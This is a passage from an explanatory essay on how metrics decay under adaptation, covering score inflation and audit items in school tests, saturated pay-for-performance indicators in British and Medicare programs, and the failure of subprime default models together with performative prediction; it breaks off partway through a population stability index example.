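If a test includes audit items from its first year, before anyone has adapted to it, inflation (I) should be zero, so the gap measures D. Any later growth in the gap is inflation. But the designers don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and audit items that appear every year may become familiar. One of Koretz and Béguin's designs tries out several sets of audit items in the first year and then rotates them. Designers who wait a few years can study past papers and test-preparation books before writing audit items, but they can no longer measure D directly.

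The usual method of keeping scores comparable across years can't show how much of a gain is real. States reuse some questions from one year to the next, and if pupils do better on those questions, the state concludes that they have learned more. When coaching has made the reused questions easier, the state counts score inflation as learning and builds it into the scale for later years.

Without a first-year baseline, researchers can still compare how far each group's score on familiar questions exceeds its score on audit items. For example, pupils near the pass mark might answer 70% of familiar questions and 58% of audit items correctly, a gap of 12 points. If other pupils score 75% and 67%, their gap is 8 points. If D is the same for both groups, inflation is 4 points higher among pupils near the pass mark. The total inflation in each group remains unknown, because inflation of 4 points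 and 0 would produce the same difference as 10 and 6.

Koretz and Barron had tried a rougher version in Kentucky, which reused some test questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, they found a modest tendency for schools with large gains to do relatively worse on new questions than on reused ones. They found no such tendency in reading. The result doesn't settle the argument with Phelps, since teachers could have remembered the reused questions. The comparison probably also underestimates inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones and coaching could have helped with both.

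#### The New York trials

Koretz and colleagues ran the first three trials of purpose-built or newly added audit items on New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. Score inflation on these tests was already well documented, so they were testing whether the method could detect it. In the first trial, they added six audit items to versions of a field test that the state was using to try out new questions. In the second, they placed up to four in each version of the real test. The third used questions on previously untested standards, which the state added when it lengthened its tests.

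In each trial, the researchers subtracted the share of audit items a pupil answered correctly from the share of other questions the pupil answered correctly. They expected a larger gap for pupils who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before, because teachers had the clearest incentive to prepare these pupils for the test.

Seven versions of the grade 4 test gave usable results, and the gap was larger for pupils near the pass mark in all seven. In six, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Low-income pupils also had a larger gap in the third trial, which had the most statistical power, but the effect was about a third as large as for pupils near the pass mark.

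Results elsewhere were mixed, and some trials found nothing. On most versions of the grade 7 test, the audit items were hardly more difficult than the other questions, which suggests they weren't unusual enough. The third trial also failed in one grade, apparently because the state had made the whole test less predictable, so the ordinary questions may have been almost as unfamiliar as the audit items. A small gap can therefore mean either that scores aren't inflated or that the audit items are too similar to the other questions.

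The gap is also a very noisy measure for individual pupils, because each answered so few audit items. The researchers discarded versions on which its reliability was below 0.05, where 1 means perfect consistency. Noise tends to hide real differences, so seven consistent results in grade 4 are fairly good evidence that audit items can detect unequal inflation, though they don't show how much of New York's total gain was real.

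Koretz and Béguin also foresaw a political obstacle, because everyone in a test-based system has an incentive to report large gains, and audit items can only reduce those gains or leave them unchanged. They concluded that the method would need a change in policy or a body with no stake in the results.

### State tests since 2009

State tests still show larger gains than NAEP, but the gap is smaller than in the earlier studies. Reardon and colleagues compared two-year changes in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 across all 50 states and Washington, DC. They excluded periods in which a state had changed its test or its pass marks, because a new scale can look like a change in performance. They also left 2019–2022 out of their main estimates because it spanned three years and included the pandemic. In the remaining 628 comparisons, gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average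 of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They describe this as roughly half the earlier estimates, although 0.05 is closer to 60% of 0.08.

| Period | Average change on NAEP | Average change on state tests | Excess on state tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | +0.026 | +0.094 | 0.068 |
| 2011–2013 | +0.033 | +0.043 | 0.009 |
| 2013–2015 | −0.033 | +0.053 | 0.086 |
| 2015–2017 | −0.013 | +0.023 | 0.036 |
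| 2017–2019 | −0.035 | +0.019 | 0.055 |
| 2022–2024 | −0.006 | +0.044 | 0.049 |

*Changes are in standard deviations of pupils' scores. The excess may differ slightly from the difference between the columns because of rounding.*

In all four two-year periods since 2013, average scores rose on state tests and fell on NAEP. Judged by NAEP alone, none of the average gain on state tests was real. Between 2019 and 2022, however, average scores fell sharply on both.

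Score inflation would produce an excess like this, but so would state tests that match what schools teach more closely than NAEP does. Reardon and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, but some of their results fit inflation poorly. Theories of score inflation predict the largest excess in the early years of a test, as teachers learn its patterns. Many states introduced new tests around 2015, yet the excess was smaller in 2015–2017 than in the next two years. This evidence is weak because the comparisons cover different states in each period. The excess since 2015 has also been larger in reading (about 0.06 in both grades) than in mathematics (0.03 in grade 4 and 0.04 in grade 8). State English tests sometimes cover skills that NAEP's reading test does not, so differences in content may explain part of the larger excess in reading.

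State tests have kept much of their ability to show which states are improving faster. After allowing for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues estimate that two-year changes on state tests and NAEP correlate at between 0.74 and 0.83. The estimate depends on how much error states introduce when they put different years' tests on the same scale, which they generally don't report. Without such error, the correlation would be only 0.58.

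Progress also varies more between states on their own tests than on NAEP. Inflation may differ from state to state, or some states may have made real progress on skills that NAEP doesn't cover. In either case, subtracting the average excess isn't enough to convert a state's gain into a likely NAEP gain. Suppose a state's scores rise by 0.10 standard deviations in two years. Subtracting the recent average excess of 0.047 leaves a gain of about 0.05. A better estimate also pulls unusually large gains toward the average, because part of a large gain tends to be specific to the state's test. With Reardon and colleagues' averages for 2015–2019 and 2022–2024, the calculation is

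estimated NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (0.10 − 0.029) ≈ 0

The first number is the average change on NAEP, and 0.029 is the average change on state tests. The factor 0.26 is the covariance between the two changes (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the observed changes on state tests. The best guess is that this state's NAEP performance hasn't changed.

The typical error of this estimate is 0.033 standard deviations, compared with 0.074 for subtracting the average excess and 0.047 for NAEP's own result. NAEP's result is imprecise because it comes from a sample of pupils. An inflated test can help measure real progress if its relationship to the audit measure is known and stable. Reardon and colleagues checked the stability by predicting NAEP changes in periods they had left out of the calculation. The typical error was 0.030 for 2022–2024, but 0.048 for 2015–2017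 and 0.057 for 2017–2019.

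## How do health services decide that an indicator has run its course?

Saturation is easier to spot than score inflation because you don't need a second test to see that almost everyone scores close to the top. Health services have a practical reason to look for it, since many pay doctors for good scores, and paying for what nearly every doctor already does buys little improvement. Researchers advising the British health service have proposed a statistical procedure for finding saturated indicators. So has the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for older people.

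### The British criteria

Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British general practices (family doctors' offices) for reaching targets in the care of common illnesses. By 2010 it had 134 indicators, and the Department of Health had agreed with doctors' negotiators to drop eight of them in April 2011. *How to identify when a performance indicator has run its course* (Reeves, Doran and colleagues, 2010) explained why those eight were chosen and suggested criteria for future removals.

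All eight indicators rewarded a check, such as measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, regardless of what the doctor did about the result. On each, the median practice checked more than 95% of eligible patients. Practices can exclude patients from the eligible group if, for example, they are very frail or can't take a particular drug. A practice with 100 patients could exclude the 20 who are hardest to reach, check the other 80 and report 100%. Two of the five statistics that Reeves and colleagues recommend therefore concern these exclusions, which the scheme calls exceptions.

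| Statistic | Evidence for removal | Blood pressure checks for diabetic patients, 2005–06 to 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Average achievement | High | Median about 99% |
| Recent trend in achievement | Steadily high, or rising and then flat | 98.8%, 99.0%, 98.9% |
| Variation in achievement between practices, and its trend | Low | Middle half of practices between 97.9% and 99.6% in the last year |
| Average exception rate, and its trend | Low | Median about 1% throughout |
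| Variation in exception rates, and its trend | Low | Middle half of practices between 0.3% and 2.1% in the last year |

The blood pressure check for diabetic patients meets all five criteria. More than 99% of practices earned the maximum payment for it, at a national cost of £3.1 million a year.

A companion indicator counted the diabetic patients whose blood pressure was controlled at or below 145/85. The median practice reached only 80% and excluded 5.7% of patients. Control may never reach 99%, since treatment doesn't work equally well for everyone. But about a tenth of practices had already reached 90% or more while excluding fewer than 2% of patients, so the others had room to improve. Reeves and colleagues judged that it would be wrong to remove this indicator. Scores for controlling blood pressure could still be used to compare practices, unlike scores for measuring it, which had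 become almost useless for that purpose.

They set no single cutoff for "high" achievement, because some targets are harder to reach than others. One option they suggest is the level that the best 10% of practices reached in an indicator's first year. A flat trend well below that level suggests that the payment is too small for the work involved, not that practices have done all they can. A high exception rate also needs an explanation before anyone drops the indicator, because doctors may be excluding patients from a check they consider pointless.

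Statistics identify candidates for removal, but the final decision also depends on policy. Removing several heart disease indicators at once, for instance, could leave the scheme unbalanced, and patients may fear that their illness will lose priority. When the Department of Health invited ideas for new indicators in 2007, it received 153 in five weeks, about half of them from national disease societies and local patient groups.

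None of the five statistics can show why scores are high. Practices might have improved through what Meyer and Gupta called positive learning, or they might have become better at recording what they already did. The statistics also describe practices while they are being paid for the check. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that they assume recent performance is a good guide to future performance, and that their method does not predict what will happen once the payments stop.

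### Medicare's "topped out" test

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adjusts its payments to dialysis facilities according to their scores on a set of measures. CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) sets two numerical conditions for calling one of these measures topped out:

P90 − P75 ≤ 2 × SE

s / m ≤ 0.10

P75 and P90 are the 75th and 90th percentiles of facilities' scores, and SE is the standard error. The percentile condition tests whether a good facility is statistically distinguishable from a very good one. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw makes the 90th percentile the benchmark for each clinical measure in this program. For the spread condition, analysts discard the highest and lowest 5% of facilities, then divide the standard deviation of the rest, s, by their mean, m. CMS calls the result the truncated coefficient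 of variation. It used the same two conditions in its *Analysis of Topped-Out Measures Finalized for the PY 2016 ESRD QIP* (2014).

One measure in the 2017 analysis scores each facility by the percentage of its patients who receive more than a minimum dose of dialysis. Doctors express the dose as Kt/V, which is the rate at which the machine clears a waste product from the blood, multiplied by treatment time and divided by the volume of water in the patient's body. Across 6,101 facilities, the 75th percentile was 96.0% and the 90th was 97.7%, with a standard error of 0.084 points. The truncated mean was 92.55% and the truncated standard deviation was 3.88 points.

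The measure easily meets the spread condition, since 3.88 / 92.55 is about 0.042. But it fails the percentile condition because the gap between the percentiles is 1.7 points, about ten times the limit of two standard errors (0.168 points). The measure is therefore not topped out. None of the 14 measures in the analysis met both conditions.

The number of facilities largely explains the size of that failure. A standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be ten times larger with a hundredth as many facilities. If the same scores had come from fewer than about 60 facilities, the 1.7-point gap would have fallen within two standard errors and the measure would have counted as topped out. With 6,101 facilities, the two percentiles have to be within 0.168 points of each other to count as topped out, a difference of about one patient in 600. Akhtar and colleagues'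 saturation index had the same problem with very large AI benchmarks.

The percentile condition also doesn't test whether a patient could use the scores to tell two facilities apart. Data from thousands of facilities can establish that the 75th and 90th percentiles differ, but each facility's score is based only on its own patients. Suppose two facilities treat 80 patients each, and their underlying rates are 96.0% and 97.7%. If patients' results are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, larger than the 1.7-point gap between the underlying rates. A single year's scores would often rank the two in the wrong order. The percentile condition can therefore keep a measure in use after it has lost most of its ability to distinguish good facilities from very good ones.

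The spread condition has a different weakness, because its result depends on whether analysts count successes or failures. If the truncated mean is 92.55% of patients with an adequate dose, it is 7.45% without one. The standard deviation is 3.88 points either way, but dividing it by 92.55 gives 0.042, while dividing it by 7.45 gives 0.52. CMS avoids this inconsistency by converting lower-is-better percentages to higher-is-better ones before dividing.

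Discarding the lowest 5% of scores removes about 305 facilities from the calculation, which stops a few extreme results from hiding how similar most facilities are. However, a regulator looking for dangerous facilities would be most interested in those 305, and a measure can still identify them when it no longer distinguishes among the rest.

CMS applies another rule to physicians in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which began in 2017 and adjusts their Medicare payments. A measure is topped out if its median score is at least 95% and scores vary too little for meaningful comparison. Healthmonix's *2021 Topped Out MIPS Quality Measures* describes a timeline in which CMS may remove a measure in the fourth year, after three consecutive years of topped-out status. CMS can remove measures with average scores in the 98th to 100th percentile range sooner.

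Until then, many topped-out measures earn at most 7 points out of 10. AdvancedMD still listed this cap for some measures in 2025. Physicians originally reported six measures for a maximum of 60 points, so a physician whose six measures were all capped could earn at most 42. Physicians in some specialties have few other measures to choose from, and MDinteractive reports that CMS kept more generous benchmarks for 19 topped-out measures for 2026.

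### When physicians choose their own measures

Both the median and the spread can mislead if the physicians who report a measure differ from those who don't. MIPS largely lets physicians choose which measures to report. In its first year, they could pick any six quality measures from a list of 271, as Glance and colleagues (2021) describe in *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*. The list has since shrunk to about 200, according to *Are the Best Worth the Wait* (2026).

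In a 2026 article in *Health Affairs Scholar*, Chung, Nicola and Rula examined topped-out measures using data on 643,558 physicians in 37 specialties, who reported 275 measures between 2017 and 2023. CMS had classed 137 of these measures, or half, as topped out. When CMS first did so, fewer than 5% of physicians in the relevant specialties were reporting more than half of the 137. The median reporting rate was 7.1%, and only 11 of the measures were reported by a majority of eligible physicians.

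With so few physicians reporting, a measure can look saturated when most physicians still have plenty of room to improve. Suppose 7% of a specialty report a measure and average 98%, while the other 93% would average 80% if they reported it. The average for the whole specialty is about 81%, but CMS sees 98%. Every reported score may be accurate, and the measure might distinguish good physicians from bad ones very well if everyone had to report it. In the selection Meyer and Gupta describe, poor performers leave, whereas here they stay in practice and report something else.

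Chung and colleagues didn't measure how the other physicians would have scored, so their study doesn't prove that the reporters were better. A low reporting rate might also mean that a measure is tedious to report or suits only part of a specialty. Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, provide more direct evidence from the programs that MIPS replaced. Large practices had to publish patient survey results but could choose whether these also counted toward their pay. Among 301 practices, 79% of the fifth with the best initial survey scores chose to have their results count in the first year, compared with 66% of the worst fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years later, after practices had learned how they scored, the figures were 96% and 68%.

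Comparisons can also mislead when organizations choose whether to take part. In a voluntary stroke program, *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* found that better hospitals were more likely to publish their results, so a hospital that looked below average among those publishing could still have been better than many that didn't. Participants' scores were also so high that they may have varied too little to distinguish between hospitals.

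Self-selection affects comparisons between physicians too. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, objected that MIPS scores aren't comparable because each clinician's total comes from a different mix of measures. Even if every measure were valid, a dermatologist might score 90 and a cardiologist 80 only because they picked from lists of different difficulty.

*Association Between Individual Primary Care Physician Merit-based Incentive Payment System Score* (Bond et al., 2022) compared the total scores of 80,246 primary care physicians in 2019 with the care of their 3.4 million patients. About 86% of the physicians had high scores, above 75 out of 100. Low scorers, with 30 points or fewer, did worse on three of five routine checks and preventive services, including mammograms, which 58% of their eligible patients had, compared with 70% for high scorers. Low scorers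 did slightly better on the other two, flu vaccination and tobacco screening.

Physicians' MIPS scores were a poor guide to their patients' health. After adjustment for differences between patients, low scorers' patients had more hospitalizations but fewer emergency visits than high scorers' patients, and did about as well on four other outcomes. On a combined measure of outcomes, 19% of low scorers were in the best fifth of physicians and 21% of high scorers were in the worst fifth. If scores were unrelated to outcomes, both figures would be about 20%. Bond told Medical Economics, in *Is MIPS missing the mark*, that the scores may reflect physicians' ability to keep up with the program's paperwork more than their clinical performance. The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether the scores lost validity as physicians adapted to the program or never had much.

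CMS has since proposed to limit physicians' choice. Health IT Answers' *MIPS Value Pathways (MVP) Adoption Survey Now Open* lists the agency's proposals for 2027, which include a core measure requirement and an end to traditional MIPS after 2028. Required measures would make saturation easier to judge but wouldn't necessarily improve care. Roberts and colleagues found that patients' experiences did not improve when large practices had to publish their survey scores.

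### What happened when payment stopped

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, used the records of 644 practices to reconstruct indicators that the British scheme had removed and no longer tracked centrally. For six indicators removed in April 2011, they estimated what performance would have been in the following year if payment had continued. Five showed no significant change. The sixth, cholesterol testing in patients with coronary heart disease, was 1.2 percentage points lower than expected.

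These results are less reassuring than they look, because practices still had a financial reason to do the tests. The scheme continued to pay for controlling blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and it counted a patient without a recent measurement as uncontrolled. A practice that stopped measuring its diabetic patients' blood pressure would have lost money on the indicator for blood pressure control.

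*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 indicators that stopped earning practices payments in 2014, using records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year, while performance on six indicators that still earned payments barely changed.

One of the 12 was thyroid testing for patients with an underactive thyroid. Reeves and colleagues had listed it in 2010 among eight saturated indicators, with a median of 96.5%, but practices kept earning money for it until 2014. It had no companion indicator, and testing fell by 12.1 percentage points when the payment stopped. Five of the six indicators that Kontopantelis and colleagues had studied earlier were on the same list, and all five had companions. Thyroid testing is only one indicator,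 but the comparison suggests that the remaining payments had sustained performance on the other five.

Some of the decline was in recording rather than care. The largest fall that Minchin and colleagues found, 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. A doctor can give such advice without entering the code that earns the payment. Laboratory results usually enter the record automatically, so the fall in thyroid testing is better evidence that practices were doing less.

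Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so England can serve as a control group. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, followed 16 indicators in both countries. After one year, recorded performance in Scotland had fallen relative to England on 12 of them. After three years, the gap was 40.2 percentage points for mental health care plans, which doctors record by ticking a box, and 13.7 for blood pressure control in patients with hypertension. Flu vaccination and drug treatment for heart disease, which practices record more reliably, did not differ significantly between the countries by then. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on the care patients received.

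*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined results from several studies. Across 31 indicators, recorded performance had fallen by a median of 10.7 percentage points one year after payment stopped and 12.8 points after three years. The median fall at three years was 18.0 points for simple checks such as blood pressure measurement, the kind of indicator Reeves and colleagues proposed to remove, although only seven of the indicators were of this kind.

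The analysis found no correlation between how far scores fell after an indicator was removed and how well practices were doing beforehand, though with 31 indicators it could have missed a weak one. Still, the result undermines the assumption that consistently high scores make an indicator safe to remove. Practices achieved those scores while they had a financial reason to keep them high.

### Keeping a saturated indicator as a guard

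An indicator that can't rank practices may still stop them from getting worse, so a health service has to decide whether that protection is worth the money. Similarly, a developer might keep running a test that every version of an AI system has passed, because a future version could fail it.

Restoring payment for an indicator with a companion is probably not worth the money. The cholesterol check that fell by 1.2 points had been worth up to £890 a year to the average practice, which missed about 2.6 patients as a result of the fall. Restoring the full payment would therefore cost roughly £340 for each additional patient tested. Kontopantelis and colleagues argue that a health service could do more good by spending such money on aspects of care where performance is still poor.

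The argument is weaker for an indicator like thyroid testing, where nothing else in the scheme rewards the work. It also depends on new payments bringing lasting gains, and Ho and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Across the indicators they could assess, recorded performance was a median of 6.1 percentage points above the previous trend one year after payments began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. If a health service moves money from an old indicator to a new one, the gain on the new one could fade while the loss on the old one remains.

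That comparison probably makes new payments look worse than they are. Many indicators were already improving before 2004, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that they would have kept improving at the same rate without payments, which isn't realistic for an indicator already near its ceiling. Performance before withdrawal was mostly stable, so the estimates of decline depend less on this kind of assumption. Ho and colleagues also compared 14 groups of similar indicators that had data for both changes. After three years, the median gain from introducing payments was 1.4 points and the median loss from withdrawing them was 3.9.

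A health service can retire an indicator gradually or in part. Reeves and colleagues suggest reducing payments over time or, when a pair of indicators covers checking and control, removing only the one for checking. According to its *Technical Specifications for ESRD QIP Measures*, CMS converted a dialysis measure of high blood calcium from a clinical measure, which scores facilities on their results, to a reporting measure, which rewards them for submitting data, starting in payment year 2025.

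Whatever happens to the payment, the health service needs to keep collecting the data so it can tell whether performance has held up. Reeves et al. and Morales et al. both recommend this. Morales et al. add that the data should depend as little as possible on what doctors choose to write down. For blood pressure, they suggest also tracking how intensively doctors prescribe drugs to lower it, since practices create almost all prescriptions electronically. If recorded blood pressure control fell but prescribing didn't, the most likely explanation would be that doctors had stopped entering their readings in the coded fields.

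## Do statistical scores decay when people adapt to them?

A credit score is a learned metric, unlike a school test mark or a hospital's death rate. To build one, a lender takes records of past borrowers, including who defaulted (stopped repaying), and fits a formula that estimates the probability of default from facts such as income and payment history. The formula describes how those facts were related to default among people who got loans at the time, so it can fail when lenders or borrowers change their behavior, even if the facts are still correct.

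Statistical scores decayed as people adapted to them in the market for American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied loans issued between 1997 and 2006 and found that a model of loan defaults fitted to the earlier loans failed on the later ones. An earlier version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) used a commercial database that by 2006 covered more than 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. The sample grew from about 24,000 loans issued in 1997 to almost 800,000 issued in 2005.

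### What lenders stopped finding out

Lenders resold about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. The investors who bought these loans could see what Rajan and colleagues call hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. They couldn't see soft information, which a loan officer can discover but can't prove to an outsider. An officer might learn in an interview that an applicant's job is at risk, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house.

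Gathering soft information takes time. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to spend that time, because it loses money if the borrower defaults. But investors pay the same price for two loans with the same hard information, so a lender that expects to sell both gains little from knowing which borrower is more likely to default.

Rajan and colleagues couldn't observe soft information, so they looked for its effect on interest rates. If loan officers act on private knowledge, borrowers with the same credit score should often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, most quickly at scores below 600, where an officer's judgment had probably mattered most.

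### How the default model failed

The researchers fitted a model to about 267,500 loans issued between 1997 and 2000. The model estimated the probability of default within two years from the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then applied the same formula to later loans.

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall (percentage points) |
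|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model underestimated defaults every year, most severely for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. The researchers also fitted separate models for borrowers with full and limited documentation, and refitted them each year. The two models' errors were about equal for loans from 2001 and 2002. For 2006 loans, the shortfall was 9.8 points for borrowers with full documentation and 20.1 points for those with limited documentation, who couldn't prove what they earned and for whom soft information had been most useful.

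The model also became worse at telling which borrowers would default. Its pseudo-R², a measure of explanatory power, was 7% on the loans used to build the model, about 3% on loans from 2001 and 1% on loans from 2006. Models do best on the data used to build them, which may explain part of the first drop. But this measure adjusts for predictions that are too high or too low on average, so the later decline suggests that the model got worse at distinguishing between borrowers, as well as misjudging the overall default rate.

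A hypothetical example shows why the model's inputs didn't reveal the change. Suppose 100 applicants have a credit score of 600 and want to borrow 90% of the value of a home. Eighty have secure jobs and a 10% chance of default, while 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance. A loan officer interviews everyone and turns the 20 away. About 10% of the borrowers default, so a model fitted to their records predicts a 10% default rate for applicants with the same score and borrowing share. When the lender stops interviewing, all 100 get loans and about 18 default, but the model still predicts 10 because its inputs are the same.

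The applicants' scores hadn't changed, and nobody had falsified anything. The model had estimated the risk of a 600 score among people a loan officer had already approved. More years of old data wouldn't have helped, because those borrowers had also passed an interview. Like the school that cut its statistics lessons, the lenders put less effort into what the score left out.

### Did falling house prices cause the errors?

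A borrower who can't keep up with payments can usually sell the house if its price has risen, so falling prices lead to more defaults. Rajan and colleagues accept that this explains some of the defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006. But the national house price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. The model had already underestimated defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, whose borrowers had two years of generally rising prices.

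For the later loans, the researchers added the actual change in state house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model each year to all earlier loans. Including house prices reduced the shortfall from 8.3 points to 4.9 for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. The researchers say about half of the shortfall remained; the exact shares are 59% and 40%. State averages can miss a slump in a single city, so house prices may explain somewhat more of the shortfall than this.

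Resale might also have made lending cheaper, so that lenders could knowingly accept riskier borrowers. In that case lenders should have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates at each credit score should have spread out, but the rates bunched together.

Borrowers might have found ways to raise their credit scores before applying, which would be gaming in the usual sense. Scores raised this way should drop soon after the loan. In a separate set of loans, the researchers found that drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores.

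They also tested whether the model becomes less accurate simply because a year or two has passed. For loans with limited documentation, they used data from earlier years to predict defaults in 1999 and 2000, when resale was still fairly low. The shortfalls were about 0.9 and 1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Together, these checks provide convincing evidence that the loss of soft information is part of the explanation, but exactly how much it explains is uncertain. The researchers had no data on how many loans each lender resold, so they relied on a market-wide trend, and other lending practices may have changed at the same time.

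### Does refitting the model solve the problem?

Lenders usually respond to a failing score by refitting it to newer data. This helped with subprime loans, but too slowly. Annual refitting cut the shortfall for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, before any allowance for house prices. Each refit still included many loans from years when lenders had screened borrowers more carefully.

Refitting is harder still when the score itself affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers may take that road and fill it.

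Suppose a model is repeatedly refitted to outcomes that average 10 plus half its published prediction. If the first prediction is 0, outcomes average 10, so the refitted model predicts 10. The next outcomes average 15, then 17.5, and the predictions approach 20, where they would stay because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If outcomes instead average 10 plus the whole prediction, the predictions rise by 10 with each refit and never settle.

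Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a general version of this case:

average outcome = s + k × prediction

Here s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, and k is the strength of the feedback. Refitting converges to s / (1 − k) if k is between −1 and 1. Otherwise, it doesn't converge unless the first prediction is already right. For example, if k is −1, s is 10 and the first prediction is 10, the predictions alternate between 10 and 0.

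An analyst can also use successive models to estimate k, the strength of the feedback. In the first case, predictions rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so k is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. The analyst can then calculate the final value of 20 without waiting for more rounds. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds, which was clearly not true of the subprime market.

### Stable models and optimal models

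Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

Risk is the average prediction error. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce:

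θ_optimal = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

Refitting leads to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The other two terms describe the error function. A larger γ means that error rises more steeply as the parameters move away from their best values, which holds each refit in place. A larger β means that a shift in the data can move those best values further. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error in the numerical case above, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of k, so the condition again says that k must lie between −1 and 1. If any of the conditions on the data or the error function fails, refitting may never converge.

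A stable model can still have a higher error than another model. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a model predicts tosses of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the model predicted 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. But the prediction with the lowest error is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

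In the paper's notation, the stable and optimal predictions exceed 50% by μ / (1 − ε) and μ / (1 − 2ε), with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average squared error is 0.1875 for the stable model and 0.1833 for the optimal one. The optimal model slightly exaggerates the coin's bias, but its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low error "steering", as opposed to "learning", in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A bank could in principle reduce its prediction error by pushing doubtful borrowers into default. "Optimal" here means easiest to predict. In the coin example, a user who wants an honest probability would be better off with the stable model.

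A developer also cannot discover a better model just by examining the data from a stable one, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal models are close when the model affects the data only weakly, given suitable conditions on the error function. When the effect is stronger, the gap can be large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which refitting converges to the model with the highest error.

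These mathematical results assume how people respond, so they don't show how strongly real borrowers react to credit scores. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust details such as their number of open credit lines, but they chose the formula for how applicants respond. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model always leads to the same data. But a default model from 1999 would have led to different data in 2006 because the resale market had grown, regardless of the model's predictions.

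Developers can make refitting settle by adding a penalty on large predictions. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty works for any positive feedback. In the case that never settled, outcomes average 10 plus the whole prediction. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, the predictions go 5, 7.5, 8.75 and approach 10. Outcomes then average 20, so the predictions are too low. But if a second item's outcomes average 15 plus its prediction, its prediction approaches 15, and the two items stay in the right order.

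Predictions can rank items in the wrong order if feedback differs between them. Hardt's example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer. Suppose people would watch video A for 10 minutes on its merits and video B for 12, but only A benefits from feedback, with k at 0.5. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 20 minutes for A and 12 for B. Both predictions come true, but anyone who uses them to measure quality will pick the worse video. Similar loops arise when AI developers refit a reward model to the latest policy's answers.

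### How banks watch for decay

The most direct check is to compare predicted with actual defaults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year. If the score is accurate, about five should default. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so eight defaults would be weak evidence of a problem. Among 10,000 customers, 800 defaults instead of the expected 500 would be overwhelming evidence.

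The lender has to wait a year for the answer, however. In the meantime, many banks check whether current customers resemble those in the data used to build the score. They divide scores, or a characteristic such as income, into bands and calculate the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is the share of customers in a band when the developers built the score, p is the share now, and Σ sums over all bands. The index is the KL divergence of p from q plus the KL divergence of q from p.

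| Score band | Share then (q) | Share now (p) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
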